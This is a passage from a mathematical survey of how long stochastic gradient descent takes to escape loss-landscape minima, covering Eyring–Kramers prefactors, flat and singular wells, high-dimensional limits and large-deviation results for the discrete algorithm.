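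Mori and colleagues then measured how long SGD took to exceed a chosen loss. In linear regression, the times over 100 runs followed the predicted power, including its dependence on n. They also tested a network with ten hidden units, whose loss had levelled off at about 0.035. They set h to the largest curvature, 95.6, and chose n = 9 because it gave good agreement. The eigenvalues alone suggested that n was around 10, but changing n by one shifts the power by only ½, so this choice matters little. Neither test measured a saddle crossing, because the regression loss has no barrier and the network test timed only when the loss passed a threshold.

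### The prefactor without detailed balance

With isotropic noise, the stationary density is a constant times exp(−2F/(ησ²)). With other noise, it has the form C(x) exp(−U(x)/η) to leading order, where C can vary with x. C affects the prefactor of the mean exit time but not the exponent.

In one dimension, the exact double integral shows the effect. If the noise variance is ηΣ(x), the mean time to reach a point e from x is

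w(x) = ∫ₓᵉ exp(U(z)/η) [ ∫₋∞ᶻ (2/(ηΣ(y))) exp(−U(y)/η) dy ] dz,

and Laplace's method gives

E[τ] ≈ 2π √( Σ(z*) / (Σ(x*) a b) ) exp(U(z*)/η).

For noise proportional to the loss, this is the formula of Mori and colleagues with n = 1. When the noise variance is a/m at the minimum and b/m at the saddle, the prefactor is 2π/a. Xie and colleagues have 2π/b because they use a different rule for noise that varies with position. SGD computes its noise at the point where each step starts, which leads to 2π/a. In the double well, the two prefactors differ by a factor of two.

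In more than one dimension, the process may also circulate. Isotropic noise prevents this by making the process reversible, a property also called detailed balance. In a quadratic well with constant noise covariance Σ, detailed balance holds exactly when Σ and the Hessian H have the same principal axes, as they do when Σ = H. Otherwise, a steady circulation remains and the Eyring–Kramers prefactor no longer applies.

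Bouchet and Reygner's correction covers this situation. Measure the parameters in units that make the noise isotropic with unit variance, and split the drift into −½∇U and the circulation Q, as before. The correction multiplies the mean time by

exp(∫ div Q dt),

with the integral taken along the most likely escape path. The divergence of Q measures how quickly the circulation spreads nearby trajectories apart. If they spread, C falls along the path, fewer trajectories reach the saddle, and the wait is longer. In an exactly quadratic well div Q is zero, so the correction comes from the stretch of the path where the quadratic approximation fails. The formula also uses the Hessians of U and replaces |λ₁(z*)| by the growth rate of the complete drift at the saddle.

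Lee and Seo's circulating drift leaves the Gibbs distribution and the exponent unchanged, so in their theorem it affects the mean transition time only through the growth rate at the saddle. In the two-parameter double well, adding q(∂F/∂y, −∂F/∂x) to the drift raises that rate from 1 to √(1 + q²) and reduces the mean transition time by the same factor. At ε = 0.025, the mean time drops from 97,900 to 69,200 for q = 1 and to 31,000 for q = 3.

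This speed-up does not necessarily apply to SGD, because SGD's circulation comes from a mismatch between the noise and the Hessian, which generally changes U and hence the exponent too.

### Directions and points without noise

If Σ is not invertible, the gradient of the loss may still carry noise into directions that receive none directly. Take a quadratic well whose Hessian H has 1 on the diagonal and k off the diagonal, where 0 < k < 1, and let unit noise act only on x₁. Solving HC + CH = Σ for C shows that reaching x₂ = r takes noise energy of at least 2(1 − k²)r²/k². With unit noise in both directions, the minimum is (1 − k²)r². Removing the noise in x₂ therefore multiplies the exponent by 2/k², which is 8 for k = ½. As k tends to zero, the exponent tends to infinity, because a push along x₁ has less and less effect on x₂.

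Hu, Zhu and colleagues assume that the noise covariance Σ is invertible, which rules out directions without noise. If Σ is proportional to the Hessian, directions with zero curvature have no noise. In an exactly quadratic well they also have no slope, so the process does not move along them. Mori and colleagues therefore consider only the n sharp directions, but this would miss any exit along a flat direction.

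The noise can also vanish at the minimum. If a network fits every training example exactly under the mean-square loss, every example's gradient is zero, so SGD started there never moves. In the formula for loss-proportional noise, F(x*) = 0 makes the quasi-potential infinite at every point other than x*.

A start close to such a minimum can turn out differently at a fixed step size. Suppose that n directions have curvature h and that F = ½h|x|². Under the covariance of Mori and colleagues, the average rate of change of log|x| is

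−h + ηh²(n − 2)/(2m).

The process approaches the minimum if this rate is negative and moves away from it if positive. The sign changes at n = 2(m/(ηh) + 1), which is also the largest effective dimension that Mori and colleagues allow for a stable minimum. For m = 10, η = 0.01 and h = 95.6, this threshold is about 23. It grows without limit as η tends to zero, so the quasi-potential does not capture this instability.

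### Flat valleys and freezing

The long-run preference for flat minima matters for training only if SGD can still move between valleys. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied when this movement stops. They trained networks on MNIST and, at many points during training, switched from SGD to gradient descent on the full dataset. Without mini-batch noise, the network descended toward the bottom of the valley it was already in.

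Later switches led to flatter endpoints with lower test loss, until what Yang and colleagues call the freezing time. The endpoints from switches after that time all misclassified nearly the same test images, which suggests that SGD had settled in one valley. They repeated the experiment 20 times for each of many combinations of step size (0.002 to 0.1) and batch size (10 to 500). With time measured as the number of steps times η, a larger ratio η/m delayed freezing and generally led to flatter final solutions.

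Their two-valley model uses Hessian-aligned noise and gives both valleys the same barrier ΔF. If the curvatures are λ_flat and λ_sharp and the noise covariance is H/m, the odds of being in the flat valley grow like

exp[ (2mΔF/η)(1/λ_flat − 1/λ_sharp) ].

This repeats the equal-depth result for the quadratic well. Yang and colleagues describe it using an effective potential, in which the noise lowers the flat valley and raises the sharp one.

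At fixed curvatures and a fixed barrier, the formula predicts a stronger preference when the noise is weaker, which is the opposite of what the experiments found. Freezing explains the discrepancy, because in the model the valleys become flatter and the barrier between them grows during training until crossings stop. Crossings stop later when the noise is stronger, and by then the valleys differ more and the odds have shifted further. Simulations of the model reproduced both trends. The network experiments did not measure the barriers, so they support this mechanism but do not confirm the escape formula.

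### Sharpness depends on the parameters

A standard objection to all results about sharp minima is that one can change the sharpness without changing the network's predictions. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, one can do this by multiplying the weights into a unit by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten. The loss ½(uv − 1)² is a minimal example. It is zero whenever uv = 1, and its non-zero curvature there is u² + v². This is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), although the product uv, which stands for the network's prediction, is the same. Laurent Dinh and colleagues made this criticism in 2017, and others responded by developing scale-invariant measures of flatness. Ibayashi and Imaizumi mention both. According to Yang and colleagues, the same rescaling symmetry accounts for part of the growth in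 flatness after they switched to full-batch descent.

Describing an existing SGD run in new coordinates changes the Hessian, the drift and the noise covariance, but the quasi-potential of each point stays the same. Running SGD on the new parameters produces a different process, which can have a different escape time. For example, replacing θ by √k θ and then running SGD amounts to multiplying the step size by k.

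The formulas for Hessian noise and for loss-proportional noise are consistent with this. In both exponents the curvature appears only in a product with the step size, such as ηλ or ηh, which stays the same if one rescales all parameters equally and adjusts the step size to match. Sharpness is therefore relative to a parametrisation and step size, and SGD can leave minima that are sharp in this sense faster. The objection is more damaging to the further claim that SGD generalises well because it avoids sharp minima. Two minima with identical predictions can differ greatly in sharpness, so one cannot tell from the escape time alone how well a minimum will perform on new data.

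## Flat minima, flat saddles and very many parameters

The loss ½(uv − 1)², the earlier example of rescaled weights, has zero curvature along its curve of minima, uv = 1. The Eyring–Kramers formula divides by the square root of the product of the curvatures at the minimum, so it gives an infinite waiting time. Zero curvature at the saddle, in a direction across the escape path, gives a waiting time of zero. Both answers are wrong because the formula replaces the loss by a quadratic near the minimum and the saddle, and the resulting Gaussian integral is infinite in a direction of zero curvature. The ratio of mass to capacity behind the formula still holds, but each integral needs a better estimate.

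### Saddles that are flat to second order

Berglund and Gentz (2008), in *The Eyring–Kramers law for potentials with nonquadratic saddles*, estimated the capacity when some curvatures at the saddle vanish. They define a saddle by its shape, as a point where two separate lower-lying regions touch. Such a point can have at most one negative curvature, but it can have several that are zero. Suppose that near the saddle, in suitable coordinates,

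F(y) ≈ F(z*) − u₁(y₁) + u₂(y₂) + ½(λ₃y₃² + … + λ_d y_d²),

where u₁ and u₂ grow away from the origin. The capacity is then

cap ≈ ε e^(−F(z*)/ε) · [ ∫ e^(−u₂(y)/ε) dy / ∫ e^(−u₁(y)/ε) dy ] · √(2πε/λ₃) ⋯ √(2πε/λ_d).

The upper integral is the effective width of the pass, and the lower one is the length of the top that the process has to cross. If both functions are quadratic, the formula gives the classical capacity. If u₂ is a multiple of y⁴, the width is of order ε^(1/4) instead of ε^(1/2), and the prefactor of the mean time shrinks like ε^(1/4) as the temperature falls. If u₁ is a multiple of y⁴, the top is longer and the prefactor grows like ε^(−1/4).

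Flat saddles are exceptional for a single loss, but they are hard to avoid when the loss depends on a parameter. In a pitchfork bifurcation,

u₂(y) = ½ky² + Cy⁴.

When k, the curvature across the pass, is positive, there is one saddle. When k becomes negative, the saddle splits into two, at y = ±√(|k|/(4C)), with a low hump between them. Adding y⁴/4 to the earlier two-parameter double well shows what happens near k = 0. The barrier is still 1/4 for k ≥ 0, and at k = 0 the capacity integral gives a mean transition time of 4.34 ε^(1/4) e^(1/(4ε)). The table compares prefactors at ε = 0.025.

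| Curvature across the pass, k | Classical prefactor | Prefactor from the capacity integral |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.44 | 4.52 |
| 1/4 | 2.22 | 2.59 |
| 1/16 | 1.11 | 1.95 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.73 |

The classical formula is accurate as long as k is much larger than √ε, which is 0.16 here. It is therefore unreliable for saddles that are close to flat, and a higher temperature makes it unreliable for more of them. Far on the other side of the bifurcation, the process can escape through either of two ordinary saddles, and their rates add.

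### Capacity as area over distance

Not every flat saddle has a loss that grows like a power of the distance. Avelin, Julin and Viitasaari (2022), in *Geometric Characterization of the Eyring-Kramers Formula*, describe the capacity without any expansion of the loss. They use two quantities:

- D is the smallest value of ∫ e^(F/ε) dl over all paths between small balls around the two minima.
- A is the smallest value of ∫ e^(−F/ε) dσ over all surfaces that separate the two balls.

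The weight e^(F/ε) makes high ground long, so the shortest path goes through the saddle. The weight e^(−F/ε) makes low ground large, so the smallest surface follows the ridge and comes down only to cross the pass. For a single saddle,

cap ≈ ε e^(F(z*)/ε) A/D.

The capacity of a parallel-plate capacitor has the same form: it is proportional to the area of the plates and inversely proportional to the distance between them. Several saddles at the same height also combine like capacitors. Capacities add for saddles side by side, and inverse capacities add for saddles in a row. *A note on the capacity estimate in metastability for generic configurations* (2022) treats general arrangements as electrical networks.

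One motivation Avelin and colleagues give is neural networks, whose minima and saddles can be completely flat in some directions. They prove an upper bound on the mean transition time that allows flat minima. They assume that the loss near each minimum is close to a convex function, so a flat bottom must be a convex set, such as a disc or a straight segment. This excludes curved valleys like uv = 1. (They print the noise term as ½√ε dB, but their formulas are for √(2ε) dB.)

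### Curved valleys of minima

Suppose that the minima form a smooth set K of dimension q, and that the loss curves upward in every direction across K. Mathematicians call such losses Morse–Bott. According to Wang and Zhu, Marouane Assal, Jean-François Bony and Laurent Michel proved Eyring–Kramers asymptotics for the small eigenvalues of these losses in 2025. The effect on the waiting time comes from the mass of the well. One takes the Gaussian integral across K and the ordinary length, area or volume along it:

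mass ≈ (2πε)^((d−q)/2) ∫_K dσ / √(det H⊥),

where H⊥ is the Hessian restricted to the directions across K. Every flat dimension removes a factor √ε from the mass of an ordinary well. If the saddle is an ordinary one, the mean time therefore contains the power ε^(−q/2). A flat stretch of length ℓ in place of a direction with curvature c multiplies the wait by ℓ√(c/(2πε)). For ℓ = 4, c = 1 and ε = 0.025 this is about 10.

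The loss ½(uv − 1)² is a small worked case. Its minima form two branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. The only way between them that does not rise above ½ goes through the origin, a saddle with curvatures 1 and −1, so the barrier is ½. Keep both weights between −R and R. Along a branch, the integral of dσ/√(u² + v²) equals ∫ du/u from 1/R to R, or 2 log R. The capacity is ε e^(−1/(2ε)), and mass over capacity gives

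E[τ] ≈ 5.01 log R · ε^(−1/2) e^(1/(2ε)).

Without the limit R the mass is infinite. The process then has no stationary distribution, and the calculation gives no finite time.

Inside a valley there is no barrier. With unit noise, a process on a flat floor covers a distance ℓ in about (ℓ/η)² steps, while descent on a slope of steepness one takes ℓ/η. Kozyrev, Lopatin and Pechen (2026), in *Generalization in Learning*, use this difference to explain grokking, where a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. They propose that training first descends to the set of zero training loss and then wanders along it towards a wider region. In the experiments they cite, fitting took about 10³ steps and generalisation about 10⁶, the square of the fitting time. These numbers fit the explanation, but the exact square depends on the distances, the slope and the noise strength,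 none of which they measured.

Kozyrev and colleagues also write the Eyring formula in terms of free energy, which for a well is −ε times the logarithm of its mass. They apply this version to how grokking time depends on the amount of data, but only as an analogy, since in their picture grokking crosses no barrier.

### Wells of any analytic shape

Sets of minima can also cross themselves, and the curvature across them can vanish at some points. A two-layer network with one weight per layer and a target output of zero has the loss ½x²y², whose minima are the two coordinate axes. No single Gaussian describes the well near the crossing, but the volume of the region where the loss is low still does.

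Let V(s) be the volume of the parameters in the well whose loss is below s, where the minimum loss is zero. For analytic losses, such volumes behave like

V(s) ≈ a s^λ (log(1/s))^(m−1) as s → 0.

In this part of the section, λ without an index is the learning coefficient of singular learning theory, not a curvature. Sumio Watanabe developed this branch of statistics for models in which many parameter values give the same predictions. The whole number m is the multiplicity of λ, not a batch size.

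| Loss of two parameters | Set of minima | V(s) for small s | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½x² + ½y² | a point | 2πs | 1 | 1 |
| ½x² + y⁴ | a point | a multiple of s^(3/4) | 3/4 | 1 |
| ½x², with y on a segment of length ℓ | a line | 2ℓ√(2s) | 1/2 | 1 |
| ½x²y², with \|x\|, \|y\| ≤ 1 | two crossing lines | 2√2 · √s log(1/s) | 1/2 | 2 |

The logarithm in the last row comes from the crossing. At a distance x from the crossing, the strip where the loss is below s has a width proportional to √s/x, and integrating 1/x gives a logarithm.

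Math for AI Safety, an online research agenda, asked how long a Langevin process takes to leave such a well over an ordinary saddle. If different regions of low loss correspond to different learned behaviours, this time indicates how long a behaviour lasts when noisy training continues. Wang and Zhu answered the question in November 2026 in their paper on singular wells. They prove that

E[τ] ≈ C ε^(λ − d/2) (log(1/ε))^(m−1) e^(ΔF/ε), with C = a Γ(λ + 1) √|det ∇²F(z*)| / ( |λ₁(z*)| (2π)^(d/2 − 1) ),

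where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. The ratio of the two sides tends to one, uniformly over any closed set of starting points in the well below the height of the saddle.

The formula is again mass divided by capacity. For the mass, write e^(−F/ε) as (1/ε) ∫ e^(−s/ε) ds over all s above F. Exchanging the order of integration gives

mass = (1/ε) ∫₀^∞ e^(−s/ε) V(s) ds = ∫₀^∞ e^(−r) V(εr) dr.

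For small ε, V(εr) is close to a ε^λ r^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1), because log(1/(εr)) differs from log(1/ε) only by log r. The integral of e^(−r) r^λ is Γ(λ + 1), so

mass ≈ a Γ(λ + 1) ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1).

Dividing by the classical capacity, which is proportional to ε^(d/2) e^(−ΔF/ε), gives the theorem.

The hard part of the proof is showing that a well of complicated shape leaves the capacity unchanged. Let h(x) again be the probability of reaching the starting set before the target. Its energy, ε ∫ |∇h|² e^(−F/ε) dx, equals the capacity and is therefore of order e^(−ΔF/ε), up to powers of ε. In the part of the well where the loss stays below some b < ΔF, the weight e^(−F/ε) is at least e^(−b/ε), so the integral of |∇h|² over that part is at most of order e^(−(ΔF − b)/ε), again up to powers of ε. A function with such a small gradient on a connected region is nearly constant, so h is close to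 1 there, whatever the shape of the well. The same argument shows that h is close to 0 in the target well, so almost all of the change in h happens at the saddle.

Wang and Zhu also have to rule out contributions to the capacity from elsewhere at the height of the saddle. They use the fact that the set where an analytic loss is at most ΔF has finitely many connected pieces, even after removing a small box around the saddle. If the saddle is the only gate, no remaining piece touches both wells, so the trial function for the capacity can be 1 on some pieces and 0 on the others. Outside the box, this function then changes only where the loss is higher than ΔF. They let ε tend to zero with the box size fixed, then shrink the box.

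The theorem covers an ordinary minimum. The region where ½(λ₁h₁² + … + λ_d h_d²) < s is an ellipsoid of volume (2πs)^(d/2) / (Γ(d/2 + 1)√det ∇²F(x*)), so λ = d/2 and m = 1, the power of ε disappears, and C becomes the Eyring–Kramers prefactor. No well has λ larger than d/2, because a smooth loss rises at most quadratically from a minimum, which makes V(s) at least a multiple of s^(d/2). If two wells have the same barrier and dimension, the process takes longer to leave the one with the smaller λ once ε is small enough. If λ is also the same, a larger m lengthens the exit time by a power of log(1/ε).

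### A well with a logarithm

Wang and Zhu work out an example with two periodic parameters, each running from 0 to 2π:

F(x, y) = (1 − cos x)²(1 + cos x) e^(½ sin x) + (1 − cos x)(1 − cos y).

The loss is zero on the whole circle x = 0 and at the single point (π, 0). Near the circle,

F ≈ ½(1 − cos y)x² + ½x⁴,

so the curvature across the circle is 1 − cos y, which is positive except at y = 0. The formula for smooth valleys would give a mass of √(2πε) ∫ dy/√(1 − cos y). This integral diverges, because the integrand is close to √2/|y| near y = 0. The term ½x⁴ stops the divergence at |y| of order ε^(1/4). Counting both sides of y = 0, the integral down to that distance is about 2√2 · ¼ log(1/ε), and

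mass ≈ √(πε) log(1/ε).

This agrees with the volume law for a = 2, λ = ½ and m = 2.

The process can go round from x = 0 to x = π in either direction. The factor e^(½ sin x) makes the route through negative x lower, with a peak of 0.744 at x ≈ −1.98, compared with 1.91 on the other side. The curvatures at the lower saddle are −1.95 and 1.39, which gives

E[τ] ≈ 1.50 ε^(−1/2) log(1/ε) e^(0.744/ε).

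This leading term is a poor approximation at ordinary temperatures. If we calculate the mass to the next order, log(1/ε) becomes log(1/ε) + 9 log 2 + 0.577, or about log(1/ε) + 6.8. The added constant is larger than the logarithm until ε falls below about 0.001. The leading term gives only 40 per cent of the corrected time at ε = 0.01, and 67 per cent at ε = 10⁻⁶. Wang and Zhu's theorem does not include error bounds, and they mention slow convergence as a reason to look for them.

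### How far the theorem is from a network

The noise in the theorem has the same strength everywhere. Under the mean-square loss, SGD's noise vanishes on the set of zero loss, which forms the well. The theorem therefore describes training with added isotropic noise better than it describes plain SGD.

The parameters must also lie in a periodic space, which is compact. Wang and Zhu say that an extension to ordinary space needs a loss that grows at infinity and control over how long the process stays far away. This restriction matters because the branches of uv = 1 have infinite mass. A penalty on large weights would keep the process in a bounded region but would also change the set of minima.

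The third restriction is that there must be a single gate, a saddle with no direction of zero curvature. ReLU networks often violate this condition because their rescaling symmetry turns one saddle into a curve of saddles, with zero curvature along the curve. The origin in the uv example is an exception only because both weights are zero there. In a larger network, a saddle where one unit has zero weights can still be flat in the directions that rescale the other units. Flat directions at the saddle widen the gate and can cancel some or all of the delay that flat directions in the well cause.

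The theorem also assumes exactly two separate sets of minima, both with zero loss. Two such sets can represent the same behaviour. For example, the two branches of uv = 1 are separate, but every point on either branch gives the same prediction.

### A million parameters

All these theorems fix the number of parameters d and let ε tend to zero. Hu and colleagues point out that training a deep network often involves d = 10⁶ and η = 10⁻⁴. The product dη is then 100, and they write that escape in this regime "lacks mathematical theory".

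One difficulty is the size of the prefactor, which is a product over d directions. With a barrier of 1/4 and unit noise, the exponential factor at η = 10⁻⁴ is e^5000. If the curvature in each of a million stable directions is one per cent larger at the saddle than at the minimum, the prefactor gains a factor of 1.01^500,000, or e^4975, and so matters about as much as the barrier. If the curvatures are one per cent smaller instead, the factor is e^(−5025), which cancels the exponential completely.

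Flat directions have a similar effect. At this temperature, ε = 5 × 10⁻⁵, replacing a direction of curvature one with a flat stretch of length one multiplies the wait by 56. About 1,240 such directions, just over a thousandth of the total, would multiply the wait by another factor of e^5000 if the saddle were not flat in the same directions.

The quadratic approximation can also fail when there are many parameters. For the loss ½y² + ¼y⁴, the quartic term multiplies the Gaussian integral by about 1 − 3ε/4. At ε = 5 × 10⁻⁵ this correction is negligible in one direction, but over a million independent directions the factors multiply to about e^(−37.5). This product cancels only if the quartic terms at the minimum and the saddle match. The accuracy of the approximation therefore depends on dε, where d is the number of directions, and not on ε alone.

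The height of the loss also stops being a useful guide to whether the process has escaped. With unit noise, each parameter adds η/4 to the average loss, so a million parameters keep it 25 above the minimum, a hundred times the barrier, while the process is still in the well. Random displacements in the other directions raise the loss by a similar amount at the saddle, so the process still has to go through the pass to leave. Real gradient noise is much weaker in most directions than in a few, so the effective number of directions may be far below d.

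Mathematicians have proved versions of the formula whose errors stay under control as the dimension grows, and even for infinitely many dimensions. Berglund describes the case of an elastic string of length L with free ends. Each point of the string sits in the double well, and neighbouring points pull on each other. The height u(x, t) of the string follows

∂u/∂t = ∂²u/∂x² + u − u³ + noise.

The two minima are the straight strings u = 1 and u = −1. For L < π the saddle between them is u = 0, with a barrier of L/4. The string has one independent direction for each wave pattern k = 0, 1, 2, …, with curvature 2 + (πk/L)² at the minima and −1 + (πk/L)² at the saddle. For large k the ratio of the two is close to 1 − 3L²/(πk)², so the infinite product converges and the prefactor is

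2^(3/4) π √( sin L / sinh(√2 L) ).

As L tends to zero, this approaches 4.44, the value for the one-parameter double well. It is 3.48 for L = 1 and 1.74 for L = 2. At L = π it vanishes because the saddle undergoes a pitchfork bifurcation, and a more careful calculation again gives a prefactor of order ε^(1/4).

The proofs approximate the string by finitely many wave patterns or grid points and show that the errors stay small however many are used. An earlier result gave a uniform bound for a chain of coupled particles, but only for particular starting distributions. Both results hold because the short waves are stiff. Their curvatures are large and nearly the same at the minimum and the saddle, so adding more of them hardly changes the waiting time. A network's loss lacks this stiffness, and many of its curvatures are close to zero.

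The results for the string also assume that L stays fixed as ε tends to zero. A long string has other stationary shapes, which change sign more often and have higher energy. Berglund notes that they contribute nothing to the transition rate at fixed L, but do contribute if L grows fast enough as the noise weakens. The lowest saddle alone then no longer determines the waiting time. The same problem could arise in a large network if its number of passes grows with its number of parameters.

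## Escape times for the discrete algorithm

The escape times derived so far are all for continuous processes. SGD moves in discrete steps, and the diffusion approximates it only up to a fixed time, so exponentially long escape times for SGD need a separate proof. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?*, applied large-deviation theory directly to the steps. The exponent in their result depends on the whole distribution of the gradient noise, not just its variance.

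### The action of a sequence of steps

Write one step as x → x − η∇F(x) + ηξ, where the gradient error ξ has mean zero and may depend on x. To follow a path φ for a short time Δt, SGD takes n = Δt/η steps from almost the same point. The average of their errors has to equal u = φ′ + ∇F, the same forcing as for the diffusion. How likely this is depends on the log moment generating function

H(x, p) = log E[exp(p·ξ)].

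In one dimension, Markov's inequality shows that the average exceeds u with probability at most exp(−n[pu − H(x, p)]), for every p > 0. By Cramér's theorem, the best choice of p gives the correct exponential rate. In any dimension the probability is therefore about exp(−nL), where

L(x, u) = max over p of { p·u − H(x, p) }.

Because n = Δt/η, multiplying over successive stretches of the path gives

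P(SGD stays close to φ) ≈ exp(−S(φ)/η), where S(φ) = ∫₀ᵀ L(φ, φ′ + ∇F) dt.

For Gaussian errors with covariance Σ, H is ½p·Σp and L is ½u·Σ⁻¹u. The resulting action is the same as the diffusion's, so the diffusion gives the right exponent for the escape time whenever the gradient noise is Gaussian.

Averaging a batch of m independent examples replaces L by mL for any distribution of errors, so the exponent is exactly proportional to m. The relative gap between the exponent and its Gaussian value therefore doesn't shrink as the batch grows. The batch average becomes more nearly normal, but the deviation needed for escape also becomes more standard deviations from the mean.

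### When the Gaussian exponent is wrong

In one dimension, climbing at speed v against a slope g has an action of L(x, v + g)/v per unit of distance. Call its smallest value p. At the best speed the derivative of L equals p, so L = pv and also L = p(v + g) − H(x, p). Together these give

H(x, p) = pg.

The quasi-potential is the integral of the positive solution p along the climb. With Gaussian noise of variance Σ, p = 2g/Σ, as before.

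Now let every error be +s or −s with equal probability, so that H = log cosh(sp). Solving the equation numerically along the climb from −1 to 0 in the double well gives these values:

| Size of the error, s | Variance | U at the barrier, diffusion | U at the barrier, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 3.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 5.6 | infinite |

At η = 0.05, the diffusion's exponential factor is too small by a factor of 2 for s = 1 and about a billion for s = 0.5. The Gaussian exponent is a good approximation only if the slope is small compared with the errors. Errors of this kind always make escape harder than Gaussian errors of equal variance do, because log cosh(sp) is at most s²p²/2.

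Skewed errors can make it easier to escape in one direction than the other. Suppose the errors have variance 1 and E[ξ³] = 0.3, so large pushes are more common to the right than to the left. To first order in the third moment, U is 0.47 for leaving the left-hand well and 0.53 for leaving the right-hand one. At η = 0.01, SGD then spends about 450 times as long in the right-hand well, although the two minima are equally deep. The diffusion uses only the variance, so it predicts equal time in each well.

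### Energy levels and the time to the global minimum

To derive long-run behaviour from single paths, Azizian and colleagues treat the stationary points as the nodes of a graph. The arrow from i to j has weight Bᵢⱼ, the least action of any path from i to j. They look at SGD once every 1/η steps and show that, from near i, it next visits j with probability about exp(−Bᵢⱼ/η). The energy Eᵢ is the smallest total weight of any set of arrows in which every node other than i has exactly one outgoing arrow and following the arrows always leads to i. In the long run, SGD is near i with probability proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/η), to leading exponential order.

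In the double well with unit Gaussian noise, the least action is ½ for each climb from a minimum to the barrier top and 0 for each descent. Both minima have energy ½, and the barrier top has energy 1. SGD is therefore near the top about e^(−1/(2η)) times as often as it is near a minimum, as in the Gibbs distribution. For Gaussian noise of constant variance σ², the energy is always 2F/σ² plus a constant. With other noise, the minima can rank differently by energy than by F, as they can for the diffusion.

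They illustrated this with 1,000 samples of SGD on Himmelblau's function, a two-parameter test function, after 20,000 steps at η = 0.01. The samples gathered around the minima as predicted. All four minima have zero loss, so the experiment did not test how SGD ranks minima of different depths.

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, then estimated the number of steps τ until SGD comes close to a global minimum. For a start in the basin of a local minimum, and after excluding an exponentially unlikely set of runs,

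η log E[τ] ≈ E,

with an error as small as one likes once η is small enough. Here E is a difference between two total costs. The first is the cheapest set of arrows that leads every node to a global minimum. The second is the cheapest set with one arrow fewer that leaves the starting minimum cut off from every global minimum. The main assumptions are:

- The loss and the length of its gradient tend to infinity far from the origin, and the gradient is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes at a bounded rate.
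- The stationary points form finitely many connected smooth pieces.
- The noise has mean zero, an invertible covariance at every point and tails no heavier than Gaussian ones.
- Every transition between pieces has a finite cost.
- For the lower bound on the time, the global minimum attracts SGD strongly enough from a large enough neighbourhood.

(The double well's gradient grows like x³, so one has to replace its outer walls by gentler ones to apply such theorems. This leaves the barrier unchanged.)

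Their example is a modified "three-hump camel" function with three minima in a row. The run starts at the middle minimum, with the global minimum on one side and another local minimum on the other. Measured from the start, the saddle towards the global minimum is 1.59 high, the other saddle is 0.82 high, and the other local minimum lies at −3.30. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², leading every node to the global minimum costs 2(1.59 + 4.12)/σ², where 4.12 is the climb out of the other local minimum. Cutting off the start costs 2 × 0.82/σ². The difference is

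E = 2 × 4.89/σ²,

and 4.89 is exactly the height of the final saddle above the other local minimum. The direct route would suggest 1.59. In the three-well example earlier, the detour was rare but dominated the mean. Here the saddle leading away from the global minimum is the lower one, so most runs take the detour when the noise is weak.

They ran SGD 500 times at each of several step sizes, with σ = 50. The times fell into two groups, roughly matching the direct route and the detour. The logarithm of the time was close to linear in 1/η. A line with the predicted slope had an R² of 0.97, and the best-fitting line had an R² of 0.99. This supports the predicted exponent, which is all the theorem determines.

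The theorem is hard to apply to neural networks because it assumes that the covariance of the mini-batch noise is invertible. If every local minimum of a loss is global, E is zero and the time grows more slowly than any exponential in 1/η. Azizian and colleagues mention results that guarantee this property for networks with a hidden layer at least as wide as the number of training examples, N. But such a network has at least N parameters, and the deviations of N gradients from their mean span at most N − 1 directions, so the covariance is not invertible. Adding noise in every direction would restore the assumption.

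### What finite steps do to the prefactor

A quadratic loss shows how the discrete process can differ from the diffusion when the exponents agree. For F = λx²/2 and Gaussian errors of unit variance, SGD's average excess loss of η/(4 − 2ηλ), found earlier, corresponds to a long-run variance of v = η/(2λ − ηλ²), while the diffusion has η/(2λ). At distance r from the minimum, SGD's density is proportional to

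exp(−r²/(2v)) = exp(−λr²/η + λ²r²/2).

The first term is the diffusion's exponent. The second does not depend on the step size η, so it multiplies the density by the same factor however small η is. For λ = 2 and r = 1, this factor is e², or about 7.4.

The second-order diffusion described earlier, with ¼η|∇F|² added to the loss, makes this worse because it raises the curvature to λ + ½ηλ² and so multiplies the density by exp(−λ²r²/2). It is more accurate for averages over a fixed time, but those averages hardly depend on what happens far from the minimum.

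For a general loss, one can insert a density of the form exp(−2F/η − c(x)) into the stationarity condition for SGD and expand in η. With unit Gaussian noise, the result is

density ∝ exp(−2F/η + ½|∇F|²).

The correction vanishes at minima and saddles. In the double well, it raises the density by 8 per cent on the steepest part of the climb. This formal calculation suggests that the Eyring–Kramers prefactor still holds for crossing a saddle when η is small. The critical layer at the saddle has a width of order √η, much larger than the step noise, which is of order η, so individual steps don't matter there.

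The correction does not vanish when the process leaves a region through a sloping boundary. For a slope g, the layer where exit is determined is only η/(2g) wide. SGD can jump across this layer in one step, or cross the boundary and return between two updates. The diffusion's prefactor for such an exit is therefore wrong by a constant factor, even in the limit of small η.

### Steps too large for the valley

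The variance η/(2λ − ηλ²) becomes infinite at ηλ = 2, where each step lands as far beyond the minimum as it started. With mini-batches, steps on some examples can overshoot even when the average step doesn't. Gess and Heydecker (2026), in *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, analysed this in a network with one hidden layer of n linear units, one-dimensional inputs sᵢ, zero labels and one example per step. While the network's prediction is small, a step on example i multiplies it by about 1 − ηλsᵢ², where λ measures the curvature.

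Suppose the multiplier has absolute value 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average of its logarithm is ½ log 0.75, which is negative, so the prediction usually shrinks. But the expected absolute value stays constant, since ½(1.5 + 0.5) = 1, and the chance that the prediction ever grows by a factor M is therefore about 1/M. In general the chance is about M^(−ϑ), where ϑ is the positive solution of

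Σ pᵢ |1 − ηλsᵢ²|^ϑ = 1

and pᵢ is the probability of drawing example i. If the average logarithm is positive instead, a spike in the loss is almost certain.

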